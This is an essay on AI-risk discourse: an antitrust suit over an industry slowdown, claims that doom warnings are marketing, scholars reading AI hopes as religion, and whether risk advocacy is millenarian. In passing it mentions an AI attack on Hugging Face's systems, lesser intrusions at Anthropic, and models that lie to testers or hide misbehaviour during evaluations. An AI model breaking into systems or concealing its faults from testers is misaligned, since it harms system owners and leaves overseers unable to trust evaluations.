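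The plaintiffs think AI can be dangerous. Their lead lawyer said that it "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. They did not object to companies lobbying for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), or to any company slowing down by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. But the companies say competition prevents them from slowing down alone. The lawsuit cites a July statement in which senior employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

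Regulation would be another way out, but the US president called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The article also reports that Chinese state media dismissed the proposed slowdown as a response to competition from China. They had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wrote that America could pace development without sacrificing its lead. If each country cites the other as its reason to hurry, the belief that rivals will build anyway becomes partly self-fulfilling.

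The 2026 requests are fairly good evidence that the company heads feel trapped, because people who wanted to race without limits would be unlikely to ask for limits. But a request commits a company to little, and Amodei's proposal required little of Anthropic alone. He committed it to admitting evaluators immediately, but the industry-wide slowdown depended on other companies and governments. A leading company could do a little more. Bostrom thinks the least harmful kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Since he puts any such lead at no more than a few months, this would allow some time for testing but not the year or two that Amodei wants.

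### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics do not believe the company heads are trapped. They think talk of doom sells AI by making it seem very powerful. When Amodei warned of civilisational dangers in January 2026, Quartz said he spoke from "a podium built out of venture capital". The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), argues that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. In his view, the story flatters men who like to think their special genius has created something beyond ordinary understanding.

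There is evidence that companies gain from such talk. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes how companies use the promise of AGI to attract investment and to excuse present harms, such as data centres' impact on the climate. It argues that warnings about existential risk have much the same effect, by making flawed systems seem all-powerful and encouraging the belief that America must beat China to them. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic and OpenAI had both already filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

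This shows that the warnings are useful to the companies, not that the companies invented them for that purpose. Some critics accept this distinction. In 2023, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* pointed out that Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried kept their names in the press by predicting an AI apocalypse, but allowed that both might really believe it.

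The dates also count against the idea that marketing produced the fear. Good and Vinge wrote about it decades before companies sold access to chatbots, and Altman wrote about it before OpenAI existed. The companies could still have taken up an old fear because it was useful to them.

Some of the people giving these warnings have left the industry or want to shut it down. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), another employee, Jon Benton, had recently done the same and said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the product altogether, so their warnings are unlikely to be meant as advertising for it.

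Warnings can also hurt the people who give them. Amodei admits in his essay that incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. His call for coordination helped prompt a lawsuit against the company. A determined critic can still call the admission advertising, since an AI that breaks into other companies' systems sounds powerful. But if both boasts and admissions count as advertising, no statement by a company could show that its head was sincere, so the accusation cannot be tested.

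Self-interest and honest belief can also coexist. A dentist who recommends an expensive crown may be sincere, but a sensible patient asks a second dentist who will not be paid for fitting it. Hinton, Coxon and the staff of MIRI can give such a second opinion on AI. However, they are more independent of the companies' profits than of one another's ideas. The *New Lines* article traces much of the current alarm to LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and where a small community worried about AI for years before most people had heard of it.

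## What do scholars find when they read AI expectations as religion?

Scholars of religion have studied expectations about AI since the 2000s. Most ask what the predictions resemble, where they came from and what they do for the people who believe them, and leave it to others to judge whether the predictions are true.

Some scholars who call an expectation about AI religious may mean that it tells a story with the same structure as a religious one, or that it descends historically from religion. Others mean that it does a job religion used to do, such as giving people a purpose, or that it belongs to an ideology that a group shares much as a congregation shares a faith. Each claim needs its own evidence. Showing that an expectation resembles a religious story does not show that it descends from religion, just as the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins do not show that they are close relatives.

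### Robert Geraci and Apocalyptic AI

The best-known comparison is by Robert Geraci, an American professor of religious studies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares ancient religious texts with modern popular science books. The ancient texts include Revelation, the letters of Paul, and Jewish apocalypses such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, both of which respond to Rome's destruction of Jerusalem. The modern books are chiefly Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Geraci calls the outlook of the modern books Apocalyptic AI because he thinks they share structure and ideas with the ancient texts. The table lists the main similarities he finds.

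| Element | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Good and evil struggle over the world | A valuable mind depends on an inferior body |
| Alienation | Good people suffer while evil rules | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| A transcendent new world | God founds a kingdom free of evil | Minds live in cyberspace and turn the cosmos into a thinking computer |
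| Purified bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | Uploaded minds move into robot bodies, and later need only virtual ones |
| Inevitability | God has already decided the outcome | Evolution and exponential progress guarantee it |

The modern books also contain a resurrection. Moravec and Kurzweil think that future minds could simulate dead people in very fine detail, and that the copies would be as good as the originals.

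The new world and the new bodies match well, but the dualism matches less closely. The ancient texts divide the world between good and evil, whereas Moravec divides a person into a mind and a body that holds it back. Bodily limits such as forgetting a phone number aren't moral failings. The force behind the change also differs, because growth in computing power involves no judgement like that of God in 4 Ezra. Not all the writers Geraci discusses agree, and the engineer Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

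Geraci thinks these writers are sometimes open about their religious side. He considers Kurzweil honest for calling his work a "spiritual quest" and writing of the need for a new religion. Geraci is interested in how far the ideas have spread. Moravec first published on mind uploading in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* in 1978. By 2009, *Rolling Stone* had profiled Kurzweil, and a film about him had sold out at a New York festival. Geraci first noticed people using apocalyptic language about AI in the early 2000s, according to a 2025 Associated Press story carried by The Journal. He told Salon (2025) that the "apocalyptic AI mindset" was now so present in the culture that people who are religious, or used to be, can build a worldview on it.

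The four books Geraci mainly studies are all hopeful. Moravec predicts that people will live in comfort while robots do the work, and he does not worry much about hostile machines because "antisocial software would sell poorly". Kurzweil admits that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity, but remains enthusiastic. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, the most pessimistic of the secondary authors Geraci discusses, thinks a disaster with runaway machines is quite likely. In Geraci's account, most of the threatening scenarios come from novelists such as Charles Stross, whose superhuman machines are selfish and domineering.

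Citing Geraci is therefore not enough to show that Yudkowsky's warnings are Apocalyptic AI. Someone who says a superintelligence would kill everybody is not promising a transcendent new world or a purified body. The warning might still fit the pattern if the person giving it sees disaster and paradise as parts of a single story, but a critic would have to show this from that person's own writings.

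### From likeness to descent

Geraci also says that beliefs about uploading and transcendent machines result from "pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract from his later book comparing India and the United States, he traces the salvation that science promises back to Christian theology and the apocalyptic thinking of medieval Europe.

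Geraci's most interesting evidence comes from Japan. In Shinto, the sacred power called *kami* can be present in rocks, trees, people and manufactured objects, and some Buddhists teach that everything has buddha-nature. When Japanese factories began installing industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some people prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate the emperor's accession. Geraci finds in Japan a tradition that welcomes robots into ordinary life, whereas the American books promise an escape from the body. The roboticist Masahiro Mori is famous for saying that robots have buddha-nature, but Geraci notes that Mori also said no one could be sure a robot would ever be conscious.

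The contrast shows that a country can develop advanced robotics without telling an apocalyptic story about it. It is weaker evidence that Christianity produces the story, because Japan also has end-times beliefs. James Hughes, an American sociologist, describes some of them in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In the thirteenth century the monk Nichiren founded one of Japan's most successful Buddhist schools on the belief that the world had entered a degenerate age. His followers expected the whole world to convert, with Japan as the base.

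Hughes also retells a Buddhist prophecy about Maitreya, the future Buddha. After a horrifying war, humanity builds a civilisation of billions of happy, healthy people who live for thousands of years and marry at 500 on average. Wishing trees in the public squares give them whatever they need. This prophecy is at least as close to the transhumanist hope as anything in Revelation, but it would be odd to conclude that Kurzweil got his ideas from it. Hughes thinks that people in all cultures have a millenarian impulse. If so, Revelation and *The Singularity Is Near* may be alike because similar wishes produced both.

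In *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, a chapter of his 2022 book *Apocalypse without God*, the political theorist Ben Jones explains why resemblances to religious apocalypses so often mislead historians. Writers who borrow from religious apocalypses will probably use similar images, but those images may also come from elsewhere, such as accounts of war. In October 2001 President George W. Bush said that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". Two scholars thought this echoed Revelation, in which kings and generals hide in caves from the wrath of God. Jones suggests that Bush mentioned caves because the Taliban were hiding in them.

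A very general template makes this mistake easier. In the template Thelot set out for the Social Science Research Council, the final stage can be either a heavenly kingdom or an advanced society without scarcity, so almost any hopeful forecast that starts from a crisis will fit.

Jones would accept a claim of descent only when a secular writer openly refers to religious apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas. His model case is Friedrich Engels, an atheist who praised the Reformation preacher Thomas Müntzer and read his vision of the kingdom of God as a communist ideal. Some writers on the Singularity pass this test. The futurist John Smart often compares his forecast of a global mind to the work of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who expected humanity to unite with God at an "Omega Point". In 2006 the Mormon Transhumanist Association published a list of parallels between the Singularity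 and the Millennium. Kurzweil is a harder case. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a joke picture of him holding a sign with the book's title, like a street prophet. The picture shows that he noticed the likeness, but not that he borrowed anything. Jones knows that his rule will miss people who absorbed religious ideas without acknowledging them, but he accepts this to reduce false discoveries.

Comparing AI expectations to religion can also hide differences. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg argued in the 1960s that Christians expect an event to break into history from outside, while believers in progress extend into the future a process already under way. Kurzweil's method puts him among the believers in progress, because he extends curves of past technological improvement. But he concludes that the curves lead to "a rupture in the fabric of human history", which sounds more like the Christian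 expectation. Blumenberg's distinction shows that Kurzweil's conclusion looks religious and his method does not, though it does not settle which group he belongs to.

### The Singularity and the Rapture

In 2012 the American theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil with modern Christians instead of ancient ones. He chose three evangelical writers, Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell, whose combined sales may exceed 100 million copies. He examined how they and Kurzweil think the future will differ from the present, what they think will cause the change, and whether they expect it to come in stages.

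Lindsey's answers are the most detailed. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), he expects Christ to lift all true believers into the air, which many evangelicals call the Rapture. Seven years of tribulation follow, then Christ's thousand-year reign, then a last rebellion. Finally, Christ takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them as a new heaven and a new earth. Lindsey thought all this could happen within about 40 years of Israel's founding in 1948.

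Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The Singularity comes at the end of the fifth, and in the sixth intelligence spreads through matter until the whole universe is awake. He also discusses the idea that a civilisation that has filled its region of space might leave for a new universe it has created. This idea reminds Cole-Turner of the Rapture.

Cole-Turner finds that Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect the great changes to start within a generation, to come in distinct stages, and to be knowable in advance. But they disagree about who causes them. Lindsey thinks that God does, that people have almost no part, and that technology mostly makes things worse. Kurzweil thinks that people start the process by building machines, and that something like a god appears only at the end.

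The likeness is mainly between Kurzweil and Lindsey. Warren thinks speculating about the date of Christ's return is futile, and Bell portrays heaven and hell largely as conditions that people create for themselves. Cole-Turner sees their vaguer views as partly an adjustment to the failure of confident schedules like Lindsey's, and he wonders whether believers in the Singularity will have to adjust similarly. He leaves open whether the likeness exists because centuries of Christianity taught people to expect a transformed future or because technologists are inventing a religion of their own.

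Cole-Turner pays less attention to fear of AI, but he suggests that Vinge is the closest secular counterpart to Lindsey. In Lindsey's story, good and evil powers fight over the future, and Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might or might not be kind.

### James Hughes's types

Hughes classifies these beliefs in more detail than anyone else discussed here. He starts with Christian theology, which sorts believers by what they think people must do to bring about the perfect world. Premillennialists believe that everything will get worse until Christ returns, and that nobody can change the timing. Postmillennialists believe that people must first build a Christian society, an idea that has inspired both campaigns against slavery and plans for theocracy. Amillennialists believe that the kingdom has already begun, for example in the church. Hughes finds all three attitudes among communists.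 Some waited for capitalism to collapse by itself, Lenin's followers thought they had to lead a revolution, and some admirers abroad believed that Stalin had already created a paradise.

Hughes then warns against four errors. Utopians are too sure that things will go well, and apocalyptics are too sure that they will go badly. Fatalists think that nothing people do will affect the outcome, and messianists think that one person, group or project has a unique role in securing a perfect world. Hughes classes Kurzweil as a utopian and Joy as an apocalyptic. He thinks most believers in the Singularity are also rather fatalistic, because they expect technology to keep advancing despite wars, bans and energy crises. He allows that a realistic assessment can sometimes justify great optimism or great pessimism, so putting someone in a category does not prove them wrong.

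In 2012, Hughes wrote that the messianic type in his 2008 chapter described Yudkowsky and his Singularity Institute (now MIRI), though the chapter does not name Yudkowsky. They believed that a small group of programmers could build a friendly superintelligence to protect humanity from dangerous ones. Hughes called their project a "semi-monastic endeavor" to build a literal *deus ex machina*, the god who arrives by stage machinery to rescue everyone at the end of some ancient plays. He considered the project magical thinking.

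The label fit MIRI's old plan quite well, but it fits less well now that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a treaty. Hughes had complained that messianists seek approval for their own mission rather than popular support for a policy, but a treaty could hardly succeed without such support.

Hughes is a transhumanist, and he and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2005. He belongs to the movement's left wing, which wants universal health care to give everyone access to enhancement. By his account, libertarians and believers in the Singularity campaigned in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association and pushed out the left. So when he called the Singularity Institute messianic in 2012, he knew its people well and had reasons to dislike their influence.

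Hughes's history of religion suggests that the fear of AI may not come from the same source as the hope. He observes that few religious movements have foretold an end with nothing good after it. Even in the Norse story of Ragnarök, in which gods and humans are defeated and the earth is destroyed, a new earth emerges and a few survivors live on it in peace. Stories of a final catastrophe without any redemption became popular only in more secular times, and they have multiplied since the invention of nuclear weapons. Someone who imagines AI killing everybody may therefore be drawing more on the fear of nuclear war than on the Book of Revelation. If Hughes is right, we cannot assume that Geraci's account of where the hope came from also explains the fear.

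### Beth Singler's fieldwork

Beth Singler, an anthropologist now at the University of Zurich, studied both hope and fear about AI, mainly by observing people. She took part in group discussions at a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university. She also followed discussions on the LessWrong forum, where she mostly read without posting.

The conference drew 50 to 60 people. Most were young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering, and men outnumbered women by about four to one. One speaker, whom Singler calls E, told them they had a duty to work towards "phasing out suffering", partly by altering people to be happier from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower classes content with a drug. E replied that low mood is linked to submission, so happier citizens would be more active and would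 change who holds power. The talk moved on to posthumans who would leave the Earth and live among the stars.

Singler calls this outlook existential hope, meaning the belief that technology can make people happier and more rational by changing their minds and bodies, and that this will be progress even if it alters what it is to be human. She thinks it follows the pattern of religious apocalypses, with technology intervening in history where God once did. The people she met disagreed, and one discussion group strongly denied it when she told them that their search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about a deity.

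She uses "existential despair" for the opposite expectation, that people will become inferior to machines, fall under their control and live badly. Her main example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a LessWrong member posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence wants to end suffering and therefore wants to have come into existence as early as possible. To give people in the past a reason to hurry, it might punish anyone who knew it could exist and didn't help build it, even by torturing simulated copies of them after their deaths. Yudkowsky banned the subject and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers.

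Some forum members themselves noticed that the Basilisk resembled religious ideas. A few said they had heard much the same thing as children in Sunday school. Others compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have so much to lose if they don't and he exists. In a 2016 survey of the community, 84.2% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 29.9% came from families without religious beliefs. Religious ideas could plausibly have reached the forum through members' upbringing, and the survey is more direct evidence that the Basilisk descends from religion than a matching image in a book. It doesn't show that members who grew up with religion found the Basilisk any more frightening than the others did.

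Singler also has an explanation that does not depend on Christianity. The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that people find things dirty when they are in the wrong place, such as soil on a kitchen table, and called this "matter out of place". Singler suggests that AI disturbs people because they perceive "mind out of place". This could explain why Twitter users joked nervously about killer robots when the company Boston Dynamics released a film of its robot leaping over obstacles, even though that robot was far from superintelligent.

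Fieldwork is a good way to learn what a belief does for people and what it leads them to do. E wanted young academics to act against suffering, not just write articles about it. Singler also describes effective altruists who pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective causes, and compares the pledge to a religious tithe. But one conference and one notorious discussion cannot show how common hope or despair is.

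The Basilisk is also a poor example of ordinary warnings about AI. It threatens people who do not help to build a superintelligence, while most people who warn about AI risk want to slow or stop its construction. It also involves eternal punishment, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to punish anyone. Singler draws her main example of hope from one group and her main example of despair from another, so her study shows little about how hope and despair fit together in one person's mind.

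### What the stories do

Some recent scholars focus less on where apocalyptic stories come from than on what they accomplish. Mascareño's *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse* (2024) compares stories about AI with stories about climate change and argues that both present a future catastrophe as inevitable but also avoidable if people act now. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, though most speakers presumably mean that the catastrophe will come unless people act. Such stories let speakers judge the present in moral terms, justify political measures and call for money. True warnings can serve these purposes as well as false ones, as climate change shows.

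The AI scholar Kate Crawford and the historian Alex Campolo use the term "enchanted determinism" for a way of talking about deep learning, the method behind most current AI. People call these systems magical because even their engineers often cannot explain the results, and then trust them to predict human life with certainty. Crawford finds this both in utopians, who see AI as the solution to everything, and in pessimists, who treat algorithms as independent agents. Both views make AI look too powerful to regulate or refuse. Her argument is more about power than faith, and it does not depend on religious prophecies about the end of the world.

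In Brickell's interview *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, Singler considers why people in AI borrow religious language while dismissing religion. She thinks many of them like to discuss life's biggest questions but regard prayers, icons and rules of behaviour as irrational leftovers from earlier stages of civilisation. Some accelerationists are more open about the comparison. The political scientist Henry Farrell notes in The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* that their movement has described itself as a "meta-religion". He also compares Marc Andreessen's manifesto for technology to a creed, counting 113 uses of "we believe" in it. He calls the opposing camps in AI "warring cults" and traces both to Vinge's 1993 essay.

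Such language is only weak evidence of religion. Football fans also talk about faith and miracles, and a movement that calls itself a meta-religion may be joking. Actual religious practice with AI is easier to identify. A Swiss church has let visitors talk to an AI Jesus, and Malaysia has an AI-powered statue of the sea goddess Mazu. But people can take part in such practices without expecting a superintelligence, and vice versa.

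Scholars with quite different interests now study the subject. In *A worried song*, written for an online forum on religion and AI, Modern (2026) starts from the view that AI's power in people's lives involves more than mathematics, algorithms and devices.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the hope and the fear about AGI belong to a single ideology. They say so many people treat building AGI as an obvious goal because of a "bundle" of seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL.

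Transhumanism is the oldest of the seven. Extropianism is its optimistic, strongly libertarian branch from the 1990s. Singularitarians expect the Singularity and want to help bring it about safely. Modern cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through the universe and remake it. Rationalists here are the community around LessWrong, who try to reason more accurately. Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good. Longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

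Gebru and Torres's main evidence is historical. They connect the bundle to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was also a leading eugenicist. They also trace people, money and ideas from one movement to the next and into the companies trying to build AGI. They argue that discriminatory attitudes were passed down with the ideas, and that companies use talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing.

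On this account, people who promise an AGI utopia and people who warn of an AGI apocalypse both assume that AGI is possible and will decide humanity's future. Many of them also want the same posthuman civilisation and differ mainly over how dangerous it would be to get there. Gebru and Torres would prefer engineers to build systems for defined tasks. They argue that engineers can test such a system against its purpose, but nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

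Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, after the acronym began circulating but before the paper appeared. They compared TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory, arguing that it turns varied and often mutually hostile groups into a single sinister force. They also accused critics who use the term of forgetting a long left-wing tradition of hope for technology. Ozy Brennan similarly argued in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that the acronym lumps together people with very different views.

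Hughes's earlier research supports part of this reply. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003, 2005 and 2007, left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. The movement's link with eugenics is also more complicated than direct descent. Hughes notes that many transhumanists see the Marxist geneticist J. B. S. Haldane as a forerunner, and that Haldane rejected the authoritarianism of eugenics and imagined people choosing their own genetic traits. The movement is still open to criticism, since parents' free choices could reflect prejudice against disabled people. But Gebru and Torres need evidence about current attitudes, because people do not share all of their predecessors' opinions.

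Gebru and Torres's argument gets some support from Hughes, who also reported in 2012 that libertarians and Singularitarians had come to dominate organised transhumanism since 2009 with the help of Peter Thiel's money. Most of a movement's members can be on the left while its richest donor is on the right, and the donor may have more say over what gets built. Claims about members' beliefs and claims about funding therefore need separate evidence.

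Tracing a shared ideology can help explain why people with similar backgrounds want the same distant future. It is less useful for explaining what they do about AGI, because the bundle of ideologies Gebru and Torres describe includes both Yudkowsky, who wants a ban, and accelerationists, who want to go faster. Gebru and Torres can answer that Yudkowsky objects only to building superintelligence too soon. That is largely true, but the two sides still disagree greatly about whether to build it at all in the coming decades.

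The pairing of utopia with extermination also predates the bundle. Good described both possibilities in 1959, decades before there were any Extropians, effective altruists or longtermists, though these groups may have helped to spread the idea.

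## Does AI risk advocacy have the features of a millenarian movement?

In June 2023, the technology investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that concern about AI risk had turned into a "millenarian apocalypse cult" (Andreessen, 2023). He based this partly on what its members seemed prepared to do. Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), a summary of the essay, mentions "extreme beliefs" about airstrikes on data centres and nuclear war. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* that March that governments enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. That proposal is alarming, but it does not by itself show millenarian belief, because governments have bombed suspected nuclear sites for unrelated reasons.

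For the rest of his evidence, Andreessen copied an encyclopedia's definition of millenarianism and inserted AI in square brackets. In the original, millenarians expect a transformation that will change everything, think that only dramatic events can change the world, and expect believers to be rewarded in a purified world afterwards. Andreessen identified the transformation with the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events with bans and airstrikes.

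He had to stretch the definition to fit AI risk advocacy. The dramatic events in the original definition change the world, whereas bans and airstrikes would keep it as it is. He also found no real reward for the believers, so he suggested that others would at least acknowledge they had been right. But if they are right and nobody stops the AI, no one will be left to acknowledge it, and if a ban works, sceptics can say there was never any danger.

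### What scholars look for

Scholars' definitions are more demanding. Norman Cohn, the British historian of medieval apocalyptic sects, listed five marks of the salvation that millenarians expect. It is collective (the faithful enjoy it together), terrestrial (it happens on this earth, not in heaven), imminent (it comes both soon and suddenly), total (life becomes perfect, not just better), and miraculous (supernatural agencies bring it about or help to).

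Cohn's five marks all describe a salvation. Someone who expects only a disaster does not fit his description, even if they expect the disaster to be collective, earthly, imminent and total.

Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religions at Loyola University New Orleans, proposed a broader definition after studying newer movements. According to CenSAMM, her definition allows the salvation to be heavenly as well as earthly and includes groups that expect extraterrestrials to intervene. The encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements* says that superhuman agencies accomplish the salvation, and that it removes "the unpleasant limitations of the human condition", a goal that a transhumanist could describe in almost the same words.

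Wessinger also distinguishes two types of millenarian. In the account PBS published, catastrophic millennialists think people and society are so evil that a cataclysm must destroy everything before the perfect world can begin. Progressive millennialists have a better opinion of human nature and think people can improve the world by working according to a divine or superhuman plan. Kurzweil is closer to the progressive type, because he expects the Singularity to result from improvements that engineers are already making.

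Yudkowsky does not belong to the catastrophic type. He expects a catastrophe, but not one that clears the way for a perfect world.

The folklorist Daniel Wojcik describes a third pattern, avertive apocalypticism, in which believers expect an imminent disaster but think they can prevent it. Some Catholic followers of apparitions of the Virgin Mary, for example, say the rosary to hold back a divine punishment. This pattern resembles AI risk advocacy much more closely than the other two. But Wojcik's chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Millennialism*, edited by Wessinger (2016), is subtitled "Using Spiritual Techniques to Prevent Worldly Catastrophe", and a treaty on computer chips is not a spiritual technique. If the pattern included every technique for preventing disaster, it would also cover a campaign for flood barriers.

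### Three groups compared

The table applies these criteria, and three others that critics often mention, to three groups. Kurzweil and Moravec are typical of the hopeful writers. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are risk advocates who want a posthuman future. Those who do not want one include Torres and Gregory Conti, a conservative writer who would like people to give up AI as they have given up human cloning, according to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

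| Mark | Hopeful Singularity writers | Risk advocates who want a posthuman future | Risk advocates who do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Yes | Yes, both the hope and the disaster | Only the disaster |
| Earthly | Yes, then spreading into space | Yes, then spreading into space | Only the disaster |
| Imminent | Usually within decades | Often, but estimates vary widely | Varies; Torres thinks nobody is close |
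| Total | Yes | Yes | Only the disaster |
| Supernatural agency | No, but a superhuman machine | No, but a superhuman machine | No, but a superhuman machine |
| An elect | Barely; people who live long enough or have their bodies frozen may benefit | No; the disaster would spare nobody | No |
| Certainty of outcome | High | From great uncertainty to near-certain doom | Varies |
| Perfected world afterwards | Yes | Only if people avoid the disaster | No |

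The hopeful writers fit the millenarian pattern best, and critics who list similarities tend to draw on this group. First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, for example, calls the Singularity a materialist version of the Rapture that leads to immortality. Advocates who want a posthuman future hope for something similar to what millenarians hope for, but they do not expect the disaster to lead to it. Those who reject that future offer no salvation, and Conti would be satisfied if life went on much as before.

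Andreessen therefore applied the word "millenarian" to the people it fits less well. He titled his own essay "Why AI Will Save the World", although the benefits he lists, such as faster growth and better decisions by leaders, fall well short of perfection.

### Natural causes and no reward

Believers in the Singularity answered such comparisons long before 2023. Steven Kaas did so in a blog post called *Rapture of the Nerds, Not*, and Hughes quotes a similar list of differences. Risk advocates use much the same list. They say that a superintelligence would have natural causes, that nobody knows what the outcome will be, that it depends on people's choices, and that believers would get no special reward.

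A change with natural causes would not be miraculous in Cohn's sense. Some hopeful writers go further, and Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* argues that the Singularity will make gods and religions redundant, because people will have gained such powers through science. But a superintelligence would by definition be superhuman, and Wessinger's superhuman agencies include ones that obey the laws of nature, such as the extraterrestrials in UFO religions.

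The two cases still differ in how people claim to know about these beings. Believers think that gods, angels and extraterrestrials, though normally unseen, contact certain people. Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who predicted a great flood in 1954, believed that beings from space guided her hand as she wrote down their messages. Risk advocates do not claim to receive messages from a future superintelligence and rely only on arguments, which anyone can read and reject.

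The clearest difference is that believing in AI risk brings no reward. Martin's follower Charles Laughead told some visiting teenagers that only 144,000 people would be saved, and added, "You see, that's pretty select, isn't it?" A paperclip maximiser would kill the people who had warned about it, including Yudkowsky, along with everyone else.

Believing in an apocalypse can still be rewarding while the belief lasts. Wennerberg accepts that safety researchers mean what they say, but suspects that some take unacknowledged pleasure in their belief, because a battle against an evil machine would be glorious whether they won or lost. He compares the endings in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In the team's preferred ending, people hold an "End Of The World Party" with champagne while they wait for superintelligence to take over. *AI 2040* gives only a few short paragraphs to a world that simply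 stops developing AI.

This is weak evidence of anyone's motives. The team says it considers a permanent stop unrealistic, and uneventful futures make dull stories whatever the writer wants. Wennerberg's suspicion also could not apply to Conti, who prefers the uneventful future.

Wennerberg is also puzzled by how calm the researchers are. He says that if he thought there was a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year, he would be out of his mind with fear, not making charts. Andreessen, by contrast, complained in 2023 that they had worked themselves into a frenzy. Each may be right about different people, since some members of the protest group Stop AI chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters while forecasters were publishing the charts. But a critic who counts both frenzy and calm as signs of a cult can't use a person's demeanour to tell whether they are in one.

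### Near-certain doom

Many advocates are quite uncertain about the outcome. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated a "maybe 20%" chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved, or because of the wider damage. That is a frightening risk, but it means he thinks the disaster will probably not happen by then. Martin, by contrast, told her followers that the flood would happen.

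Critics can answer that Yudkowsky and Soares both put the odds of doom above 95%, so they can no longer distinguish themselves from William Miller by saying that nobody knows how things will turn out.

Advocates can still say that the outcome depends on human choice, because a treaty could prevent a catastrophe, whereas no treaty could have postponed the Second Coming that Miller expected in 1843. This difference is less decisive than they may think, because Wojcik's category includes Catholics who say the rosary to prevent a punishment, and they also believe that the outcome depends on what people do. The important difference is in the reason to expect the action to work, since closing a data centre stops the computers inside it whatever anybody believes.

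The near-certainty also raises the question of whether anything could show it to be mistaken. Andreessen asked what hypothesis the advocates were testing and what would falsify it. Sigal Samuel argued that Yudkowsky and Soares were promoting a worldview rather than making an argument. The danger is that a worldview can explain any observation. Its holders can treat an AI's lies to its testers as evidence of misalignment, and perfect behavior as evidence that the AI is clever enough to hide it.

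Probability theory limits such reasoning. Suppose an advocate thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being misaligned. She expects a misaligned model to misbehave in one test out of ten, because it often conceals its faults, and a well-aligned one to misbehave in one out of a hundred. After one test, her estimate should rise to 91% if the model misbehaves and fall, but only to 48%, if it behaves well.

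So it can be reasonable to find bad behaviour very alarming and good behaviour only slightly reassuring. But small reassurances add up, and after ten independent tests without misbehaviour, her estimate should fall to about 28%. If it is still 50%, she is ignoring the tests, and if good and bad behaviour both make her more worried, she is reasoning badly. An advocate who expects near-perfect concealment can discount good behaviour almost entirely, but should then say what other evidence would change her mind.

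Building a superintelligence and waiting is not a useful way to test the claim that it would kill everyone. Predictions about a full nuclear war have the same problem, so people judge them by testing the parts, such as what a warhead does to a city or how smoke affects sunlight. Advocates can likewise make testable predictions about weaker systems or about how quickly AI will improve.

### How soon?

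An intelligence explosion would satisfy the "suddenly" part of Cohn's definition of imminence, which also requires that the event come soon. Decades of forecasts provide evidence on whether it will.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a database that Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had assembled. It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

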